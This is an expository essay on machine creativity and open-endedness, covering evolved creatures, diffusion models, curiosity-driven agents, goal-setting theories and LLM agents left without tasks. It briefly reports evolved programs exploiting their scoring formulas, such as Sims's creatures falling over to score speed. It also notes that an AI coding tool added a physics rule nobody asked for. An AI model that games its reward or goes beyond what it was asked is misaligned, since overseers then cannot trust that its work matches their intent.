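A process can also do exactly what its designers specified and still produce something they never wanted. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for true stories of being surprised, and published 32 of the 90 submissions. Most involve a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate and determines which ones reproduce.

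In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. Their bodies were connected blocks, and simple neural networks controlled the joints. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for useful legs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed, so that falling no longer raised its score.

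In work from 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They first used a simulation to build a large collection of gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. An algorithm looked for the fastest gait for each combination of contact times. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, which the team assumed was impossible. But the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

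Both results surprised the experts who had written the programs, so they are good evidence against Lovelace's view, but they are weaker evidence of purposeless creativity. Sims's creatures did just what his formula rewarded, and they surprised him because the formula didn't fully capture what he had in mind. Cully's algorithm was closer to novelty search because it looked for many different gaits instead of one best gait, but it still selected each one for speed.

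Whether the results meet the standard definition of creativity depends on what counts as valuable. Falling over is valuable for getting a high score but not for walking. Sims treated it as a fault, while Cully's team had a gait that might be useful to a robot with six damaged feet. The collection also consists of the best stories that people remembered, so we can't use it to estimate how often artificial evolution produces anything worth keeping.

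### New pictures from imperfect copying

Image generators are a stranger case, because their originality comes from failing at the training goal. Many are diffusion models. Engineers gradually add random noise to training images until nothing else is visible, and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

At each step, the network estimates the "score", which is the direction in which to change the picture to make it more probable. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with what would happen if a network learned this perfectly. For a noisy picture x and training images y₁, y₂ and so on, the ideal score is

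s(x) = [1/(1 − a²)] × Σ Wᵢ × (a·yᵢ − x)

The number a measures how much of the original image is left at that level of noise, and it falls from nearly 1 at the start of the noising process to 0 at the end. Wᵢ is the probability that x began as training image yᵢ. The formula therefore pulls the picture towards every training image at once, but most strongly towards those with the highest Wᵢ. As the picture moves closer to one of them, that image's Wᵢ rises and the pull towards it grows, until the picture becomes an exact copy.

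A perfectly trained diffusion model would produce only its training images. Real models produce new images, so they must fall short of their training objective in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to two limits of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

The first limit is locality, meaning that such a network calculates how to change each pixel using only a small patch around it. It estimates separately for each patch which training image the patch came from, so opposite corners of a picture may turn into parts of different images. The other limit is translational equivariance, meaning that the network treats all positions alike. A patch can therefore come to resemble a piece from anywhere in a training image, not only from the same spot. The resulting picture is a mosaic of small pieces that fit their neighbours.

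Kamb and Ganguli give a simple example with two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could make only those two pictures. A model that looks at patches of three by three pixels can make a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the same colour as the majority of its patch.

The theory makes detailed predictions. Kamb and Ganguli wrote down the best possible score under these limits and used it to generate pictures without training a network. They took only the size of the patches, which shrinks as the picture takes shape, from trained networks. They gave their formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results. The median r², which would be 1 for a perfect match, was roughly 0.9 or higher on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces.

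The formula even predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Towards the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a sleeve can form on one side of a garment regardless of how many the garment already has.

The theory matches models less closely when they also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such model, the median r² was 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. Attention seemed to turn the mosaic into a more coherent object, and the theory doesn't yet explain how. It therefore explains small image models very well, but larger ones only partly.

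In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, since it joins familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. It also shows a difference between the training objective and the engineers' purpose, which the pure-purpose claim tends to conflate. Perfect copying would satisfy the objective better than new pictures do, but the engineers would have little use for copies of photographs they already have.

The model does not need to drift or daydream to produce original results. Its limits largely account for them, as the walls did in the maze. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that creativity depends on constraints, and that even lucky discoveries depend on prior understanding. The maze and the mosaics fit the first claim better than the second, because a patch of pixels can satisfy a constraint without understanding anything.

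### Novelty that never runs out

Even a vast number of new pictures can become monotonous. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard, calling a system open-ended to an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which

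E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E means the average over chance. In other words, an observer who stops learning will keep meeting things that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if seeing more items always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A television showing random static fails the test. Once viewers have learned the statistics of static, it shows them nothing new, even though no two moments are the same. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels at random, the television may stay surprising, but watching earlier channels doesn't help viewers predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a much more advanced alien.

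Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics fail for the same reason as the static. Once an observer knows which pieces can go together, another thousand pictures will be no harder to predict on average. Hughes and colleagues made a similar point about the large models of 2024, because their makers had trained them on fixed collections of data. They allowed for two exceptions: developers retrain models on new data, and a model can combine ideas in new ways if something outside it checks the results.

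One of their examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a Go program that became superhuman by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that beat human experts and that the experts could learn from. Another is AdA, an agent that practised on a huge range of simulated tasks, although its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such a system would by definition outdo people at a wide range of tasks, and people make progress by continually inventing things, so the system would have to keep inventing too. They doubt that a fixed collection of data could teach this, because people seldom write down how they came up with their inventions. The system would instead have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results.

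The argument is plausible for science, where there is always something left to discover. It is less convincing for superhuman ability in general, because a machine could become better than everyone at every existing job and then stop improving, and people would eventually have learned all they could from it. The claim is also about superhuman AI, while an AGI only has to match people. However, people as a group are open-ended by this definition.

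Stanley goes further, according to Budd and Scarfe, and thinks that an intelligent system must keep pursuing interesting things for their own sake. Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't require that, since it concerns what a system produces, not why. AlphaGo qualified while trying only to win at Go. A more general machine could qualify by working through problems people set for it, if its answers kept surprising them and they could keep learning from the answers.

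## Can a machine choose goals of its own?

Novelty search uses a score to guide the evolution of a whole population of robots, without rewarding them for reaching a target. Engineers have also built single agents that act without an outside task, usually through intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent computes from its own learning or surprise. Such an agent might get a reward for opening a door and finding something it had not predicted, whereas a chess program gets one for winning.

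### Rewarding surprise

The simplest version rewards an agent for its prediction errors. Jürgen Schmidhuber built one in 1990, which he describes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent predicts what it will observe next, acts, and receives a reward in proportion to its error. It also learns to predict better, so a familiar room soon stops producing reward and the agent has to go elsewhere.

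In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents to seek outcomes they predicted poorly. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. One neural network condensed each screen into a list of numbers, and another predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. If the list had only two numbers, a prediction of (2, 5) and an outcome of (3, 7) would earn a reward of 1² + 2², or 5.

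The researchers used the game's score only to evaluate the agents, which never received it. Even so, the best version outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when hit. As the agent removed bricks, the remaining pattern became more complicated, so following its curiosity also earned it points. It learned to stay alive only because losing its last life restored the full wall, which it had seen many times and could already predict.

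Burda and colleagues think the results partly reflect how people design games. Designers make games that show players new things as they progress, so an agent that seeks surprise will tend to score points. In games where seeking surprise did not lead to points, curious agents sometimes scored lower than agents that acted at random.

Random events can also trap such an agent, which is a well-known problem. In one test, agents had to cross a virtual maze of nine rooms. Those rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, while those with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the last room consistently. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded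 for raw error does no better than random in noisy surroundings of this kind.

The agent stays at the television because its prediction error there never falls. A non-random pattern would also keep it there if it were too complicated for the agent's predictor.

### Rewarding progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong. Suppose an agent looks at each of three things five times and makes the following prediction errors.

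| What the agent looks at | Error on each look | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random static | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 0 |
| A puzzle box | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 20 | 6 |

An agent rewarded for error will choose the static, but one rewarded for reducing its error will choose the box, because it earns no reward from the static or the wall. It will leave the box when its error stops falling, so the same reward formula produces something like curiosity at first and something like boredom later.

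Progress is harder to measure than error. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that an agent's error rises when it watches the television and falls when it looks away. A measure that compared one moment with the next would count looking away as progress, and the agent could collect reward by glancing back and forth. The measure has to compare errors on the same thing before and after learning. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another remedy, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the result of a fixed calculation on each image. A repeated image soon becomes familiar, but a television that kept showing new images could still trap the agent.

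Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) called their version of the idea Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that it also ran on a real robot. The robot concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities became more complex in a sequence nobody had specified.

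Schmidhuber later extended the principle to art and science. He treats learning as compression, because someone who finds a pattern in her observations can describe them more briefly. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, replaces a long list of facts about falling objects. An agent's intrinsic reward is the number of bits it saves. Someone who has just heard a song ten times has nothing more to compress in it, and she may find no pattern in a very strange one, so she will prefer something in between. Schmidhuber suggests that the creativity of artists and scientists is a by-product of this drive.

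His evidence for that was mostly anecdotal (he noticed himself grinning in the mirror as he learned to juggle), but other researchers have since tested whether people follow their own progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues had 382 people guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. In three of the four monster families, a monster's appearance predicted its food, by rules of increasing difficulty, while in the fourth the food was random. People had 250 turns and could choose any family on each one.

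About half the participants were told only to finish. They spent 23 percent of their turns on the random family, and nearly 30 percent of them mastered all three learnable families without being asked to. The rest were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and they spent 37 percent of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The goal they were given apparently led some of them, like the agent with the television, to spend time on something they could not learn.

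In both groups, a statistical model predicted people's choices best when it included both their success rate and their recent improvement. Among people whose choices mainly followed improvement, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought difficulty. Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, likewise found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it.

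These findings make learning progress a plausible part of human curiosity, and *The Curious U* describes it as an easily computed approximation to optimal learning. Schmidhuber accepts that a sufficiently general learner would discover curiosity wherever it helped. He thinks engineers should build it in anyway, because real machines have limited computing power and outside rewards are often rare. His view is compatible with Branwen's claim that an ideal explorer would place no value on information in itself, since no real machine is ideal.

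### Agents that set their own goals

A curious agent seeks situations where it can learn, but it need not be trying to achieve anything in particular. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use "autotelic" for agents that generate goals, pursue them and learn to achieve them. They define a goal as a description of what to bring about, together with a function that measures how close the agent has come.

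A robot arm at a table with some blocks could set its own goals. It looks at the table and picks a goal, such as moving the red block to the left. It tries, scores the attempt with that goal's scoring function, and adjusts its behaviour. If the block ends up on the right, the arm can relabel the attempt as a success at moving the block to the right, and learn from that too. Then it picks another goal. Over time it may also learn new ways to describe goals, measure success and decide what to practise next.

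Agents vary in how much of their goal-setting they do themselves. In the simplest designs, engineers supply the possible goals and the measures of success, and the agent only chooses among them. Whether the agent makes even that choice can depend on how one describes the system. For example, the game-playing program Agent57 chooses, at the start of each training episode, how to weigh curiosity against the game's score. Its makers described this choice as a technique for adjusting the reward, separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues count the same mechanism as part of the agent, so under their description Agent57 chooses its own goals.

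Some engineers ask LLMs to suggest goals, assuming that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* by comparing five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players were offered no reward for learning the recipes and did not know that a test would follow.

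People tended to work through the potions and then go back over them. They guessed 40 percent of recipes correctly during the game and 64 percent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply in the test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, although its choices were less varied than people's. These models date from 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so newer models may choose differently. The experiment does show that a model can be good at reaching goals without choosing them as people do.

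Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that current LLM agents are not curious. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it works, so its varied answers are only samples from what it already encodes. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, act in order to improve them, and keep what it has learned. A fully open-ended one must also choose what to investigate. They know of no system that does all five. The closest, AutoDiscovery, chooses its own questions, but only about datasets that people give it.

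They concede that an LLM can satisfy the first two conditions by learning from the text it is given. They object that the possible gain in knowledge doesn't determine what the model does next. Engineers could change that, and some systems already act to improve their predictions. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs until 2029, aims to develop creative AI that does not depend on human examples.

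### Gershman's two levels

Gershman offers a theory of which goals an agent should choose. His agent has two levels. The lower level pursues a goal, such as a place in a maze, and receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The upper level chooses the goal using a "subjective function", so called because its result depends on the agent's state as well as the outside world.

The lower level keeps an estimate, V̂, of how much reward it can expect from where it is, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it compares the estimate with what happens. The prediction error is

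δ = R + γV̂(next) − V̂(now)

R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks future rewards. The error δ is positive when things are going better than the agent estimated. The upper level chooses the goal with the largest expected sum of these errors, with later errors also counting for less.

Most of that sum cancels out. The estimate for the next place appears with a plus sign in one error and with a minus sign in the following one. If the agent holds its estimates fixed while it does the calculation, only the rewards and the starting estimate remain:

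U = V − V̂

V is the average reward the agent would actually get from pursuing the goal, and U is how strongly the goal attracts the agent. Suppose an agent can head for a tower, a pond or a cave.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Attraction U at first | Attraction U after it has learned about the tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pond | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cave | 3 | 8 | −5 | −5 |

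The agent goes to the tower first. Once it has learned that the tower is worth 10, its attraction to the tower is 0, and it leaves for the pond. An agent that maximised value would stay at the tower, since nothing else is worth as much.

Unpredictable rewards do not keep Gershman's agent engaged for long either. A slot machine that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability has an average payout of 10. When the agent's estimate reaches 10, the good and bad surprises cancel and U is 0.

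Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function.

1. It should lead the agent to a broad range of goals and not round and round a few of them.
2. The range should grow efficiently. The agent should prefer goals it can achieve and move on soon after achieving them.
3. It should reuse calculations that the agent already makes in pursuing goals.
4. The agent should not be able to satisfy it by self-deception, for instance by deciding that everything is wonderful.
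5. It should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent's situation.

He argues that expected prediction error meets all five. An agent that decided everything was wonderful would raise its estimates too, so it would no longer expect pleasant surprises.

In the example, however, the agent runs out of goals, because it can find new things to do only while its environment contains them. After the pond, nothing is left with a positive U. Gershman also describes a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂, in which α sets how much plain value counts. When α is 0.2, the fully learned tower has an attraction of 2 (10 − 8) and the pond 1.4 (7 − 5.6), so the agent goes back to the tower and stays there.

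A more serious problem is how the agent could know U in advance. If it knew that the tower was worth 10, it would correct its estimate and lose interest before setting out. It has to predict that a goal will surprise it without knowing by how much. It might do this by learning that similar places have turned out better than expected. Gershman accepts that the theory is not yet a practical algorithm and that nobody knows how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals.

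Some evidence suggests that people care about prediction errors. In a gambling task, people's reported happiness depended strongly on whether recent results were better or worse than expected. People also often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. The theory can explain the pigeons that paid for useless information and the people who avoid a genetic test, because an agent should seek news if its estimates are too low and avoid it if they are too high. But Gershman infers the pigeons' pessimism partly from their choices, so this explanation needs an independent measure of what they expected.

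### A purpose one level up?

Someone watching Gershman's agent would see it run to a tower, lose interest and set off for a pond, for no apparent reason. An engineer with access to its estimates could predict both choices. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the general point that in curious and autotelic designs, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. A defender of the pure-purpose claim can therefore correctly name this agent's goal before looking at its behaviour.

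Gershman himself points out that any agent of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary reward maximiser with a single level, by treating facts about the agent as facts about its surroundings. Hunger, for example, can be part of the situation the agent responds to, as rain is. If the agent's current goal and estimates are also part of the situation, then expected surprise is one more reward that depends on the situation.

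The rewriting shows that an agent can choose its own goals within the usual mathematics of reward. It doesn't show that the goals are means to something else, because the same rewriting works for every rule of choice, including one that rates all goals equally and picks one at random. The rewriting is too easy to be very informative, as is describing a stone as maximising utility by lying still.

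An agent that settles on a goal can ignore everything else for a while, which makes its problem much smaller. But it may persist with a goal that has turned out badly, as people do, whereas a single-level maximiser with unlimited computing power would reconsider at every step.

If a rule one level up makes the machine's activity purposeful, the same should be true of people. Colas and colleagues note that people discover skills without a particular future task in mind, but that their tendency to do so came from evolution, which favoured reproductive success. In 2009, Terry Burrows cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds, a world record. Something in his brain made that goal attractive, and it may have worked rather like U. That process explains why he wanted to be fast, but it would be odd to say he cleaned the windows as a means to prediction error, because the cause of a goal does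 not have to be a further goal.

The agent gives up the tower as soon as U reaches 0, but this doesn't show that it chose the tower for some other end. Someone who works only for money leaves when the pay stops, but people also give up crosswords they enjoyed for their own sake once they become too easy. It matters more whether the agent uses the higher aim to make its choices. Gershman's upper level does, because it compares goals by how much surprise each should bring. The agent as a whole therefore chooses the tower for a purpose, even though its lower level is rewarded only for getting there. A machine that picked new goals out of habit, without calculating anything like U, would be closer to Burrows.

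People may also differ from these machines in having no fixed rule. In the monster experiment, a single instruction shifted people's preference from easy families to hard ones. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls engineered motivation a synthetic version of human motivation, which involves an interest in the task itself and sometimes changing the task to make it more enjoyable. Engineers could let a machine revise its rule, as Deutsch thinks an AGI must be able to. Either another rule or chance would then have to determine the revisions, and the same is true when people change what they care about.

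*Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) describes another view, that a machine can have a purpose of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence, as a living thing does. This might explain why an animal's hunger belongs to the animal in a way that a programmed reward does not belong to a robot. It explains play less well, because animals play mostly when they are fed and safe.

Choosing one's own goals is different from having none. An autotelic agent resembles the children who followed a spiral to a box of stickers, because its goal may be pointless but each step serves that goal. The woman on the telephone drew a snail without setting out to draw one. Gershman's agent couldn't draw one that way, because its lower level has nothing to pursue until the upper level picks a goal.

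## What do AI agents do when they are given no task?

An LLM agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. People usually give agents a task, but since 2025 several teams have run them without one and recorded what they did.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time as agents, three times each. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could save notes and write to a human operator, who answered but didn't usually start conversations. After each response, the program restarted the agent with the agent's own last message, until it had completed ten cycles.

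All 18 agents found something to do. Seven used their freedom to set up and manage a project. One of these, running OpenAI's o3, worked on a method for finding short routes that was inspired by how ants forage. In this method, simulated ants mark good paths with a scent, and the agent proposed adding a second scent to warn them off bad ones. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then traced through the code step by step and listed four bugs.

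Four agents experimented on themselves. One, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and then designed an easier version of the test. The other seven agents philosophised, mostly about their own nature. One of them, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank, and applied it to itself.

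An agent's behavior often depended on its model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Three runs per model is very few, and Szeider used settings that allow little randomness in word choice, which tends to make repeated runs alike. But the three runs of Grok 4 fell into three different patterns at the least random setting, so the settings can't fully explain why other models' runs were so similar.

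The agents also had some direction. Their prompt described them as designed for continuous exploration. The operator told the Gemini agent that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. An objection from the operator led the Opus agent to switch from loose analogies to scientific theories.

### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* describes a much longer experiment, in which the agents had simulated bodies. A team at MIT put thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a small island for thirty hours. The island had raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a written description of where everything was and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

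There was no way to win on the island. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, the program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program returned the objects to their starting positions and cleared the agent's working context, so only its notes and files carried over.

Agent 9 reached the top of the Spire in its second hour by climbing on the rock and a stack of cubes. It then discovered that new cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough, and used 31 cubes to spell its name, Eko. In the next hour it threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial. After the reset returned the ring, the agent used it as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes set up as pins. From the fifteenth hour on, it laid out a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations.

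The MIT team found four signs of play in the recordings.

1. The agents made up rules that they didn't need. Agent 1 built a monument, put eight cubes around it and tried to hop the whole way round without touching the ground.
2. They returned to activities in new forms. Agent 12 drew a figure with the cubes in 25 sessions in a row, and made a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.
3. They made believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went and stood where the hour hand would be.
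4. They pursued goals that served no further purpose, and held them lightly. Agent 10 recorded fifty rounds of juggling two blocks, then realised that they had taken 2.4 seconds in all, less time than a single throw needs to come down. Its program had been snatching the blocks back as soon as it released them. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

These overlap with Burghardt's criteria for animal play, except that his requirement that the animal be well fed and relaxed has no obvious counterpart in a program.

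Other models played much less. The team also ran two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. An AI judge scored Opus about five times as high as Haiku on each of the four signs over the first ten hours. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported drawing a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying their files or resting.

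### Did playing teach them anything?

After the thirty hours, the team gave each agent four tasks it had not known about, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of new agents that had never seen the island. On one task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, while the new agents got 3.5. On another, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with 2 of the 13 new agents. The twelve cubes are enough for only two such towers, so an agent has to know how to make more cubes to build a third.

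The model's weights had not changed, so whatever the agents had learned had to be in their notes. To test this, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and reran the tasks. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, Agent 2 averaged two towers, down from six, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed about the same.

Some of the notes were wrong. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this advice. Agent 12 had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the tests.

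Six agents also found a technique that the designers had not known about. A block flies much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump, because the block keeps some of the agent's upward speed. Agent 9 tested this by throwing a block on the way down, and the block rose less, as expected. After the researchers deleted the technique from Agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. An AI coding tool had added the rule that blocks keep some of the thrower's speed while writing the island's code, though nobody had asked for it.

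These tests show that time on the island was useful, but not that play was. No group of agents spent thirty hours on set exercises, and such a group might have learned more. The techniques that mattered came from climbing, throwing and deliberate testing. Agent 12, which spent most of its time drawing, never learned to climb.

One of the newcomers better illustrates how idle exploration can turn out to be useful. Its task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. It built two, concluded correctly that twelve cubes allowed no more, and recorded the goal as met. With time left over, it set itself the "fun challenge" of climbing a platform to fetch the rock, though it had no reason to think this would help with the towers. After bringing the rock down, it found a cube that had not been there before. It then threw the rock to see whether a hard landing would produce more cubes, and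 ended up with at least five towers.

### Agents that read and reread

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) got very different results in *Read and Ignore*. They tested ten models, mostly small or older ones, in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The agents could read and write files, run simple programs, or finish early. In 1,800 of the 2,400 runs, the researchers told the agent to do what it wanted, told it to explore and decide what to do, or told it only that it had no assigned task. In the other 600, they asked for a short summary of the files.

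Under the open-ended prompts, the agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. Kozachek and Srivastava call a run idle if the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time, and 80.3 percent of the open-ended runs were idle. The agents still kept reading, and across all the runs they spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files.

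The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from none for Google's Gemma 3 to 90 percent for Apertus, an open model with eight billion parameters. A high share was not a sign of inventiveness, since over half of Apertus's runs ended with only boilerplate. In a typical run, Meta's Llama 3.1 spent 36 of its 50 turns listing the contents of folders. In between, it created four empty folders and wrote a placeholder file three times.

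In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, and Kozachek and Srivastava point out that some runs they recorded as inaction would otherwise have ended in a question. Such a question wouldn't show a lack of imagination, since an office worker who found a stranger's budget on her desk might also ask what to do with it.

### Why the results differ

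| | Szeider | *Is this machine playing?* | Kozachek and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six leading models of 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.7 | Ten mostly small or older models |
| Surroundings | Saved notes and an operator who replied | An island with things to climb, stack and throw | Folders of office records |
| Length of a run | Ten cycles | Thirty hours | At most 50 turns, about 140 seconds on average |
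| Usual result | Projects, self-experiments or philosophy | Building, games and experiments | Reading without writing anything |

The comparison of the three Claude models on the island suggests that stronger models do more. But GPT-5.5 is far stronger than anything Kozachek and Srivastava tested, and it still did little on the island. Strength therefore can't be enough, and how a company trains its model after the initial training on text probably matters too.

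One model, Claude Sonnet 4, took part in both of the studies without an island. It stayed active in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32 percent of its open-ended runs among the office records. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of activity. Szeider counted philosophy as an activity, but an agent in the office study that reflected on its own nature for fifty turns, without writing a file or setting itself a task, would have counted as idle.

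The wording of a prompt can also change the result so much that a single percentage for how often a model acts without a task means very little. Kozachek and Srivastava tried two other ways of telling agents to do what they wanted: "Do whatever you would like to do" and "It is entirely up to you what you do". With the original wording, a small model called Qwen2.5 wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of its runs on the college records. With the new wordings, the figure was 0 percent for one and 100 percent for the other.

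Memory probably helped the island agents. Agent 12 began its sessions by reviewing a list of the figures it had made, then chose one that wasn't on it. An agent in the office study had no earlier work to vary, because it started from nothing each time and had a few minutes at most.

Putting records in the folders hardly changed how often agents produced something. The same ten models did so in 18.7 percent of runs with the records and 16 percent in an almost empty folder, a difference that could easily be chance. The office's dullness alone therefore probably doesn't explain why agents produced less there than on the island. The island may also have helped because it responded to what agents did. For example, a thrown rock lands somewhere and may do something unexpected, while a staffing table stays the same however often an agent reads it.

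### Two copies of the same model

In tests described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected pairs of copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most of them were exchanging thoughts on cosmic unity, phrases in Sanskrit, emoji or blank space.

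Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to do this. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times each, and one conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he had prepared a way to sort the conversations into categories, but nearly all fell into the same one.

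The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to play, so freedom was not what produced it. In one test, an auditor tried to draw the model into a dangerous scheme, and the conversation moved from hidden computer networks to Buddhist verse. Copies of a model have the same tendencies, so when two of them talk, each reply may push the other copy a little further in a direction it was already likely to go.

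Later models behaved differently. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations, with 200 conversations for each model. Spiritual bliss occurred in 32 percent of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none of those between models from the 4.5 generation on. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended with the two trading single emoji.

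The copies of Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent but couldn't end their conversations. In 55 percent of them, they ended up repeatedly discussing why the conversation would not end. In one example, they discussed whether their uncertainty about their own experience was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it together, and said goodbye. One then promised not to answer again, and the other agreed to stop. The next message was a picture of a turtle, and more emoji and goodbyes followed.

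This repetition counts against the idea that a model left to itself will keep inventing things. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps surprising an observer who can also learn from it. An observer learns little from seeing the same spiral two thousand times. Anthropic noticed that some pairs began by inventing a small task or question, but this structure faded within a few turns. Similarly, before the MIT team introduced the hourly resets, the island agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

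The conversations do exaggerate the problem, because the experiment made the copies continue for thirty turns even if they had nothing left to discuss. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any bliss set in. Two people who had to keep talking after saying goodbye might not do much better, although one of them would presumably change the subject eventually.

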